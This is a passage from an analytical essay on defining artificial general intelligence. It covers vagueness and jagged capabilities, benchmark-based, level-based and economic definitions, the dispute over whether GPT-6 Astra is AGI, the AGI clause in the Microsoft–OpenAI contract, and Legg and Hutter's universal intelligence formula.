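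Giving people and models the same simple task provides better evidence that machines lack the human minimum. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tasks adapted from tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the player opens boxes to look for a hidden token. Each time the player finds it, the token moves to a box where it has not been before, so the player has to keep track of which boxes are still worth opening. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of tokens found multiplied by the share of guesses that were not pointless, such as reopening a box already found empty.

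When the boxes appeared as a picture, eleven people working only from memory averaged 0.96 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one. The models had a complete record of their earlier moves, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. On the text versions of all the tasks, the best models equalled or beat the people. The people did about as well at the box task in either format.

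Eleven people are a small sample, and these gaps may have closed since developers released stronger models. The results still show that a machine can reason well about a situation described in words but fail when the same situation appears as a picture. Nobody would expect a person with normal sight to have one ability without the other.

Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems as excelling on difficult benchmarks while failing some basic tasks. Jaggedness can be hard to see. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. Measurement of jaggedness is still at an early stage, according to *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), and no agreed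 scale exists.

### Three systems and six abilities

To see how jaggedness affects a definition, suppose people agree on a list of six abilities and on which of them each of three systems has.

| Ability | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation | yes | yes | no |
| Doing mathematics | yes | yes | no |
| Writing software | yes | yes | no |
| Reading pictures | yes | no | yes |
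| Remembering last month's work | yes | no | yes |
| Learning a job from a few demonstrations | no | yes | yes |

Each pair of systems shares at least one ability, but no ability belongs to all three, as with Wittgenstein's games. If AGI requires three of the six abilities, all three systems qualify. A cutoff of four excludes Cedar, a cutoff of five leaves only Alder, and none of them has all six. Someone who thinks learning is essential will accept Birch and Cedar but reject Alder, even though it has the most abilities.

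Weighting the abilities changes the result again. If the first three abilities count for two points each and the others for one, with a pass mark of six out of nine, Alder gets eight points, Birch seven and Cedar three, so Alder and Birch pass. If pictures, memory and learning count for two points instead, Alder gets seven, Birch five and Cedar six, so Alder and Cedar pass.

Even the number of abilities is partly a matter of choice. If the machine Birch has four of six listed abilities, including mathematics, it falls short of a 70 per cent cutoff. If the list instead counts algebra, geometry and statistics separately, and Birch can do all three, the same machine has six of eight abilities and passes.

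The entries in the table are vague as well. Suppose a person can learn to sort invoices from ten demonstrations, while Alder needs 10,000. Ten is clearly "a few". One more demonstration can hardly matter, so eleven is a few, and so is twelve. If we repeat this step enough times, we conclude that 10,000 is a few and that Alder has all six abilities. We can also count down from 10,000, which is clearly not a few. Then 9,999 isn't either, and we eventually conclude that ten is not a few and that people can't learn from a few demonstrations.

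This is the sorites paradox. Its name comes from the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning seems to show that a single grain of sand is a heap. Any exact cutoff for "a few" blocks the argument by making one of the steps false. A cutoff at 50, for instance, makes the step between 50 and 51 false. As with "tall", the choice of cutoff is partly arbitrary, and anyone who defines AGI has to choose a cutoff for every ability on the list.

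### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even if everyone agreed on every cutoff, there would still be the problem that Friedrich Waismann called open texture, which Shapiro saw in "method". Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It is unclear whether this creature would still be a cat. A rule about size would settle the first case but not the next one that nobody had foreseen.

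Language models have already produced surprises of this kind. When we ask whether a person can do a puzzle, we normally assume that the answer will be much the same in an hour. Haznitrama and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro three times under identical conditions on the easy picture version of the box task. It averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so its scores varied nearly as much as they could have. Whether it "can do" the task depends on whether we count its best, average or worst run, a choice people rarely had to make when they talked about human abilities.

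Software can also be copied. If one copy of a program learns Portuguese and another learns accounting, it is unclear whether there is now one system with both skills or two systems with one each. Neither more testing nor a different pass mark would settle this.

### A word that people want to win

A lot can depend on where the threshold for AGI is set, which gives people reasons to resist one another's definitions. By contrast, few people care whether "tall" starts at 185 cm or 186 cm.

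In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. Calling a government democratic is praise as well as description, so people who disagree about what makes a government good each claim the word for the kind they favour, and more facts about governments won't settle the dispute. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. The word expresses approval, the concept has many parts, people revise it as new cases appear, and rivals use it while knowing that others use it differently. Whoever sets the definition of AGI also decides when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which can affect the company's value and the rules it has to follow.

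Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, likewise find that the definitions rest on incompatible values. A definition based on paid work and one based on learning new skills reflect different ideas of what is worth having in a machine, so a better test of either would not make their supporters agree.

Gallie's account doesn't fit AGI perfectly. He also required the rivals to recognise a shared exemplar, an original case that each claims to follow best, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but many definitions require only that a machine do what people do, by whatever means. AGI also isn't always a term of praise, since Gubrud, who first used it, was warning about an arms race.

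### Which human?

A comparison with human ability has to specify the people, the tasks, and, as Aguilera Briones points out, the help and effort allowed.

In the box task, the human standard depends on whether people can see a record of their earlier moves. Averaged over all versions, they scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with the record. A model that scored 0.94 would beat people working from memory but lose to people with the record. It's hard to say which comparison is fair. The model needs the record because it doesn't keep track of the game between moves. People can manage without one, but they often write things down.

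The format of a test matters too. In another of the tasks, the player works out the missing item in a pattern. People choosing from eight options got about 81 per cent right when the patterns were drawings, but only 43 per cent when they were strings of symbols. The items were not the same, and only nine people tried the symbols, so the exact difference means little. But GPT-5 got 54 per cent on the symbols, so whether it has reached human level at abstract reasoning depends on whether one compares it with the human average for symbols or for drawings.

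### Does the vagueness do any harm?

In June 2026 Irving compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area, which is a clear destination from far away but a vague one on arrival. A driver leaving Chicago for the Bay Area knows to head west and doesn't need to know where the region begins. That question comes up only near the end of the trip, when she probably has a street address to look for. By this comparison, disputes about whether AGI has arrived are to be expected at this stage and don't show that the term was ever a bad guide.

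*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* makes a similar comparison with someone who says "Let's go to New York!" while standing in Times Square, and infers from disagreement about AGI that it must be very close. One reader replied that, by the same reasoning, the second coming must be upon us, since people also disagree heavily about what it will look like. This is a good objection because people can disagree about a badly defined word whether the thing it names is near or far off. The inference would be stronger if people had once agreed that no machine was AGI and now disagreed about particular machines, which is at least part of what has happened.

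Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that the term was useful when AGI was far off but thinks it is now worse than useless. In a 2026 post she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every existing program did one narrow thing, people could refer to all these ideas at once and be understood. Now the best systems exceed some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. One speaker may mean a chatbot with access to tools, while another means a machine that could run civilisation without people, and they may not notice the difference. Her evidence is that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away.

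Toner recommends naming the specific change one has in mind, such as fully automated AI research if the worry is that AI will speed up its own development, or AI that maintains its own supply of energy and chips if the expectation is that machines will do without people. These are easier to argue about than AGI, but some of her other suggestions are less clear. "AI that is as adaptable as humans" again leaves open which humans are meant, and whether a machine is conscious may be harder to settle than whether it is AGI. She thinks "superintelligence" is still far enough away to be a helpful direction, but one of her readers replied that misleading definitions of the term were already appearing.

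Irving's comparison and Toner's complaint are compatible because they concern different uses of the word. A vague target is good enough for people trying to build something, as MIRI argued, but a contract or law that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a clear boundary, and so does a forecast that people want to check.

If Toner is right that current systems already meet some people's definitions of AGI, the claim that AGI is impossible is false under those definitions. Someone who still argues that it is impossible would have to choose a stricter definition and explain why the ones already met are not reasonable ways to make the term precise.

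## What do definitions by lists of abilities, levels and economic output settle?

A working definition of AGI has to specify which abilities count, how good a machine must be at them, and whom to compare it with. Google DeepMind sorts systems into levels, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety scores them on ten abilities, and OpenAI compares them with people at paid work. Each approach settles some of these questions and leaves others to whoever applies it.

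### Levels of performance

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions for Google DeepMind, from Turing's game to OpenAI's charter. They concluded that a definition should be about what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it is conscious. It should also require both breadth and quality, since a program that attempts everything but is often wrong isn't what most people mean by AGI. And they wanted stages, like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, instead of a single threshold.

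In their scheme, a system is narrow if it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The scheme also grades the system's performance. The examples below are theirs and date from January 2024.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
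| 2. Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

The table can be used to classify definitions as well as machines. People who said in 2023 that language models were already AGI meant level 1. Morris and colleagues think most older definitions fit level 2 best, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. By their account, several companies had already reached level 1, so nobody can prove that level impossible.

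The scheme doesn't specify the tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, and no such set exists. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes level 2 as requiring median performance across "most tasks", which raises the question of how many tasks there are. The scheme also divides systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this all-or-nothing treatment of generality and proposed five degrees of it, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The degrees add detail, but someone still has to decide how to count tasks, such as whether mathematics is one task or three.

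The choice of tasks also affects what "competent" means, because each percentile refers only to people who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would compare a machine's written English only with that of literate adults, for example. If the list consists of 100 trades, each practised by one adult in fifty, a typical adult knows two of them. A machine would count as competent if it equalled the median practitioner in 51, which is more trades than anyone has ever known. But if the list consists of things nearly everyone does, such as telling a story or planning a meal, an ordinary person comes close to the same level. Depending on the list, Level 2 can therefore require roughly what one ordinary adult can do or far more than any one person can.

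### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built up from a century of mental tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to a total score, and a score of 100 signifies AGI.

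| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The points come from many small tasks. To test long-term storage, for example, an evaluator might tell the system about a film and ask a week later what its main conflict was. GPT-5 could use a lot of text within one conversation, which made it seem to remember more than it did. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", where a strong ability hides the lack of another.

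Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks without tying the definition to a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a new system with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date when a company trains its model on the answers, but it also means two graders can reach different totals for the same system. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

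The score depends heavily on which abilities are counted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the psychologists' list had 16 broad abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues removed six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and bodily movement. If all 16 counted equally, a program without a body could score perfectly on the other ten and still get only 62.5 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight, so a chatbot could get at most 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the body because they wanted to measure the mind and not its motors and sensors. That is reasonable, but including the body is also reasonable for someone who wants a robot that can do physical work such as cooking.

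The smaller weights are just as hard to justify. Planning is worth one point, common sense and calculus are worth two each, and the quality of a synthetic voice is worth three. Hendrycks and colleagues give each broad ability equal weight to favour breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

The score also doesn't quite match the written definition. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a total of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, not just anyone with a college degree. The tests include keeping a musical beat and knowing the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule. A well-educated adult who has no sense of rhythm and remembers little chemistry would score below 100. A machine that matched this person exactly would be AGI by the written definition but not by the score.

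### Equal averages, different machines

Suppose system X scores 60 per cent on all ten abilities, while system Y scores 100 per cent on six and zero on the other four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 60. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 60 for X but 0 for Y, because a single zero makes the product zero. Their lowest scores are also 60 and 0. So whether Y is as close to AGI as X or much further away depends on how the scores are combined.

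Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as members of one family. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. The lower p is, the less strengths make up for weaknesses. X gets 60 for every value of p. For positive values of p, Y gets 100 × 0.6^(1/p), which is 60 when p is 1, 36 when p is ½ and about 13 when p is ¼.

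Fourati calculates the mean for every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure X still gets 60, but Y drops to about 16. He applied the measure to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, using a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of the published 57. GPT-4's score fell from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24.

He argues that the lower numbers are more realistic, partly because GPT-5 had scored between about 10 and 18 per cent, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a set of puzzles does not measure the same thing as a percentage of human ability, and the two could easily match by chance for two or three models.

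The measure also depends heavily on how zeros are treated. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16 because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the whole result from becoming zero. If he had used 1 per cent instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39. The ordinary average hides GPT-5's worst weakness, but the geometric mean can change this much because of a difference between zero and 1 per cent that no memory test could reliably detect.

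A rule based on the lowest score has a further problem, because some people also score zero on an ability. Fourati holds that an AI that fails completely at perception can't be called general. Under the same rule, a blind mathematician would score zero for seeing pictures and so have no general intelligence, a conclusion that almost nobody accepts.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and requires a system's worst result in each family to pass a threshold, rather than averaging the scores. A high score in mathematics therefore can't make up for a bad memory, but someone has to set a threshold for each family. To count as AGI under this proposal, a system must also keep improving itself without help, a condition most definitions don't include.

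How to combine the scores depends on what the machine is for. A support worker has to understand a customer, find the right account and remember what a colleague promised. Someone who can't do one of these will do the job badly however good they are at the others, so the lowest score matters most. A company that can choose which jobs to give a machine may care more about the machine's strengths. It might find plenty of work for Y, which is perfect at six things, and none for X, which is mediocre at everything.

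Under all these rules, a system's total is 100 exactly when it scores 100 on every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues require a total of 100 for AGI, so the choice of average can't change whether they count a system as AGI. It affects only partial scores, such as the claim that GPT-5 is 57 per cent AGI, and any definition with a lower pass mark. They warn that a system could have a total of 90 and still form no lasting memories, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

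### A profile without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, goes further and has no total score. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the machine outperformed in each faculty.

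This specifies which people to compare the machine with, and it provides the human measurements that, according to Burnell and colleagues, earlier proposals lacked. But researchers still have a lot of freedom in choosing which abilities to list. Hendrycks and colleagues also count ten abilities, but their list is different. They give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten because it depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several abilities.

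Burnell and colleagues describe several possible profiles but set no pass mark for AGI. They do set a necessary condition by saying that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. But they also think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. If one of the ten faculties is irrelevant, a machine could be poor at it without losing anything that matters, so the condition may be too strict.

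One of their profiles is a machine that beats the median person on all ten faculties. Few people could do this, though it sounds modest. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Such people are more common than that because human abilities tend to go together. Suppose each of a person's scores is a random number minus a handicap shared by all ten, and all eleven numbers are drawn independently from the same bell curve. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5, close to what psychologists find for broad abilities. The person is above the median on everything only if the handicap is the smallest of the eleven numbers, which happens one time in eleven.

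Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a model together with the instructions, tools and other software that companies now sell with it, often called a harness. They acknowledge that the model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They say the people compared with the system should at least have the same tools.

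### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An economic definition doesn't need a list of mental abilities, because employers and customers already put prices on people's work. Morris and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it offers a possible measure and doesn't depend on how the systems work.

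The word "most" is ambiguous because work can be measured by pay or by number of workers. Suppose 30 of a country's 100 workers do desk work and earn $100,000 each, while the other 70 do manual work and earn $40,000 each. A program that outperforms people at all the desk work and none of the manual work covers 52 per cent of the work by pay, but only 30 per cent by number of workers. It is therefore AGI only if "most" is measured by pay.

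Prices also change when machines take over the work. If competition from the program halves the price of desk work, desk work's share of total value drops to about 35 per cent. The program would then no longer outperform people at most economically valuable work, even when work is measured by pay, though it had not got any worse. Using prices from before the program arrived would avoid this, but the charter does not specify a date.

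The charter also doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, and a machine could be better than the average accountant but worse than a good one. Because the charter refers to "systems", a thousand separate programs, each good at only one job, might satisfy it together. Those programs could transform the economy without any one of them having the breadth of ability that people have.

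Morris and colleagues object that some abilities have no clear price. A person can be good at comforting a friend without ever being paid for it. They also think a definition should concern what a system could do, not what people have allowed it to do. If a country's law required a human lawyer to draft contracts, a program that could draft every one of them would produce no economic value from that ability. The definition could instead count what the program would earn if the law allowed it, but that is much harder to measure than actual earnings.

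Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a narrower economic test, in which an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. The result would be easy to check, but a program that only traded shares could pass. Suleyman also meant the test for what he called "artificial capable intelligence" rather than AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues separate human-level ability from economic effects, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A machine could therefore be AGI in their sense but too expensive to replace anyone.

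### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Aguilera Briones has shown how much the type of definition affects whether a system counts as AGI. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was unclear under economic definitions, because there was too little evidence about machines replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so others might classify some differently.

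OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger system, in September 2026. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He suggested that people might look back on this period as when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived." Neither statement included a definition of AGI or a test for it.

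The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which the player gets no written instructions and has to discover the goal, learn how an unfamiliar environment works and plan its actions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scored Astra at 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. With an adapter that preserved Astra's reasoning state from one request to the next, the score was 99.9 per cent. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

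Someone who cites 62.7 per cent and someone who cites 99.9 per cent may agree on all the facts, because the same model earned both scores with different software around it. The neutral harness seems fairer for comparing OpenAI's model with a competitor's, while the higher score is more informative about what a customer with the right software can get Astra to do. People playing the puzzles remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so one could argue that the adapter only gives Astra something every human player already has. One could also argue that a general intelligence should not need an adapter built for it.

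ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark would not prove AGI. The benchmark comes from the researcher François Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system that can't solve puzzles that ordinary people find easy lacks something people have, so failure is good evidence against AGI. Success removes that evidence but doesn't show that the system can manage a project for a month or notice that a colleague is upset.

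On other tests, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on a test of using a computer, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Each percentage depends on how hard the test's designers made the questions, so the scores are not on a common scale and can't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work in the way that a person might be.

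The AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed, and found that none was generally accepted. It also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities. For Turing's imitation game, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Inferring Astra's abilities from earlier models is probably safe for conversation, but it would be risky for abilities that can change when a company retrains a model.

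Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied to Huang with a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. An earlier list by Marcus had five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of those five might show that a system is not AGI, but doubted that passing them would show that it is. The programming task is also too strict a test of general intelligence, since very few people can write 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

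A dispute about Astra therefore contains some questions that a test could answer and others that need a decision about the word.

| Definition | What a test could find out | What somebody would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, from Morris and colleagues | How Astra ranks among skilled adults at each task | Which tasks to include, and how many it must pass |
| A total of 100, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Whether Astra can do each listed task | How much credit to give for memories kept in outside notes |
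| OpenAI's charter | Which kinds of paid work Astra does better than people | Whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or pay |
| The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage | How many of the ten Astra completes | Whether eight out of ten is enough |

It also matters which system the claim is about. Within days of the statements by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe moving fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the argument, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. The AGI Society noted that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. The work of both models might support Brockman's claim about the era, but the internal model's work can't support a claim that Astra is AGI.

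### A contract that needed a verdict

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI because their partnership agreement had a clause about it. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. Billions of dollars could have depended on whether a borderline system counted as AGI, so OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low threshold and Microsoft a high one.

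TechCrunch reported that the two companies considered treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the report in order to reject the idea. A contract needs a test that can be checked, and profit is far easier to check than general intelligence. But the test misclassifies clear cases in both directions. A narrow product could make $100 billion, and a machine with every human ability could make nothing if its owner gave it away. The test therefore stipulates a new meaning for "AGI" rather than sharpening the old one. It is also less exact than it seems, since an AI that "can" generate a profit might not have done so yet.

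OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. According to Exame, Microsoft would previously have lost its privileged access to the technology as soon as AGI was officially recognised, but the new agreement secured its rights until 2032. An independent panel was to declare when OpenAI had reached AGI.

A panel can decide whether a machine counts as AGI without defining the term, much as a jury decides whether a driver took reasonable care although nobody can say exactly where reasonable care begins. This works because both parties agree in advance to accept the decision. It doesn't make the term more exact, because a different panel could reach the opposite verdict on the same machine and test results. Whoever chooses the panel can also affect the answer before any testing begins.

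On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, this time removing AGI from it. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, interprets that phrase as ending an earlier term under which the payments would have lasted until OpenAI achieved AGI. Exame reports that the amendment also removed the panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

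The change probably had other reasons besides the vagueness of the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to offer its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract. But OpenAI (2026) listed greater predictability as a benefit of the new terms, and a date is much more predictable than a verdict on general intelligence. Less than five months later, Brockman said he thought AGI was here, but by then neither Microsoft's licence nor OpenAI's payments depended on whether he was right.

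## Can general intelligence be defined by a formula?

Definitions based on lists, levels or pay require someone to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. A formula that covered every possible task might avoid that choice. The simplest such formula would count all tasks equally, but then every learner would get the same score.

### Why all learners tie when all tasks count equally

Suppose three kinds of mushroom grow in a wood, and each kind is either safe or poisonous, which makes eight possible cases. A learner finds out about the first two kinds and has to predict the third. If the first two are safe, two cases remain: all three are safe, or only the third is poisonous. Either prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three possible findings about the first two kinds, so any learner, whether a careful statistician or someone who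 always says "poisonous", is right in half of the eight cases.

This is a small instance of the No Free Lunch theorem. David Wolpert published the version for learners in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) explains that every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems.

The tie between the two learners disappears if some cases count for more. Related mushrooms are often alike, so suppose "all safe" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six cases have 1/12 each. The learner that expects the third kind to match the first two when they agree, and says "safe" when they differ, is now right two times in three. The learner that expects the third kind to be the odd one out when the first two agree, and also says "safe" when they differ, is right only one time in three. *Statistical Learning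 Theory* (2008) identifies the equal weighting as the crucial step in the theorem.

Equal weighting is also a strange choice, because almost all the problems in the average have no pattern to learn. For example, the labels for a thousand kinds of mushroom can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, but programs at least ten bits shorter than the string can produce at most one in 512 of the possible strings.

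People often cite the no free lunch theorem as evidence that no general-purpose learning algorithm can exist. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) disputes this, and proves that some algorithms do better than others on average if simpler problems count for more. The best of these algorithms are theoretical ideals. A program can get closer and closer to their answers, but it can't detect when it has reached them. The theorem does rule out defining "general" as doing better than other learners on average when every imaginable problem counts equally. A measure of general ability needs a task distribution, which assigns each task a probability that determines how much it counts.

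### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a task distribution that favours simple tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition that they drew from the work of psychologists, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned it into this formula:

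Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The Greek letter π stands for the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that chooses actions. Mathematically, the agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action.

An environment, μ, is a rule that takes the same history and returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

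V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter had to decide how much early rewards should count against later ones. One agent might earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but after round 640 the explorer is ahead. The usual solution is a discount rate, which shrinks later rewards by a fixed proportion per round, but somebody has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without such a parameter, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

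K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a trillion coin tosses would almost certainly need a program about as long as the list of results. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate and that respects the limit on rewards. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

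They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 for k = 5. Someone who answered 58 on an intelligence test would be marked wrong, although 58 fits the evidence equally well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The argument certainly has a gap. Preferring simple explanations is good advice, but it doesn't follow that an environment should matter exactly half as much if its description is one bit longer.

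The formula gives sensible results for some simple comparisons. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess has only a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit. But Legg and Hutter didn't know how a person would score. They thought people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Υ therefore ranks agents but doesn't settle which of them have roughly the breadth of ability that people have.

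Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes the formula hard to turn into a practical test. The original reply was that a definition doesn't have to be a test. For example, mathematicians can define a random sequence exactly, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

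### The highest score and the scores just below it

The agent with the highest possible Υ is called AIXI. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so defining AGI as an agent with the highest possible Υ would make AGI provably impossible.

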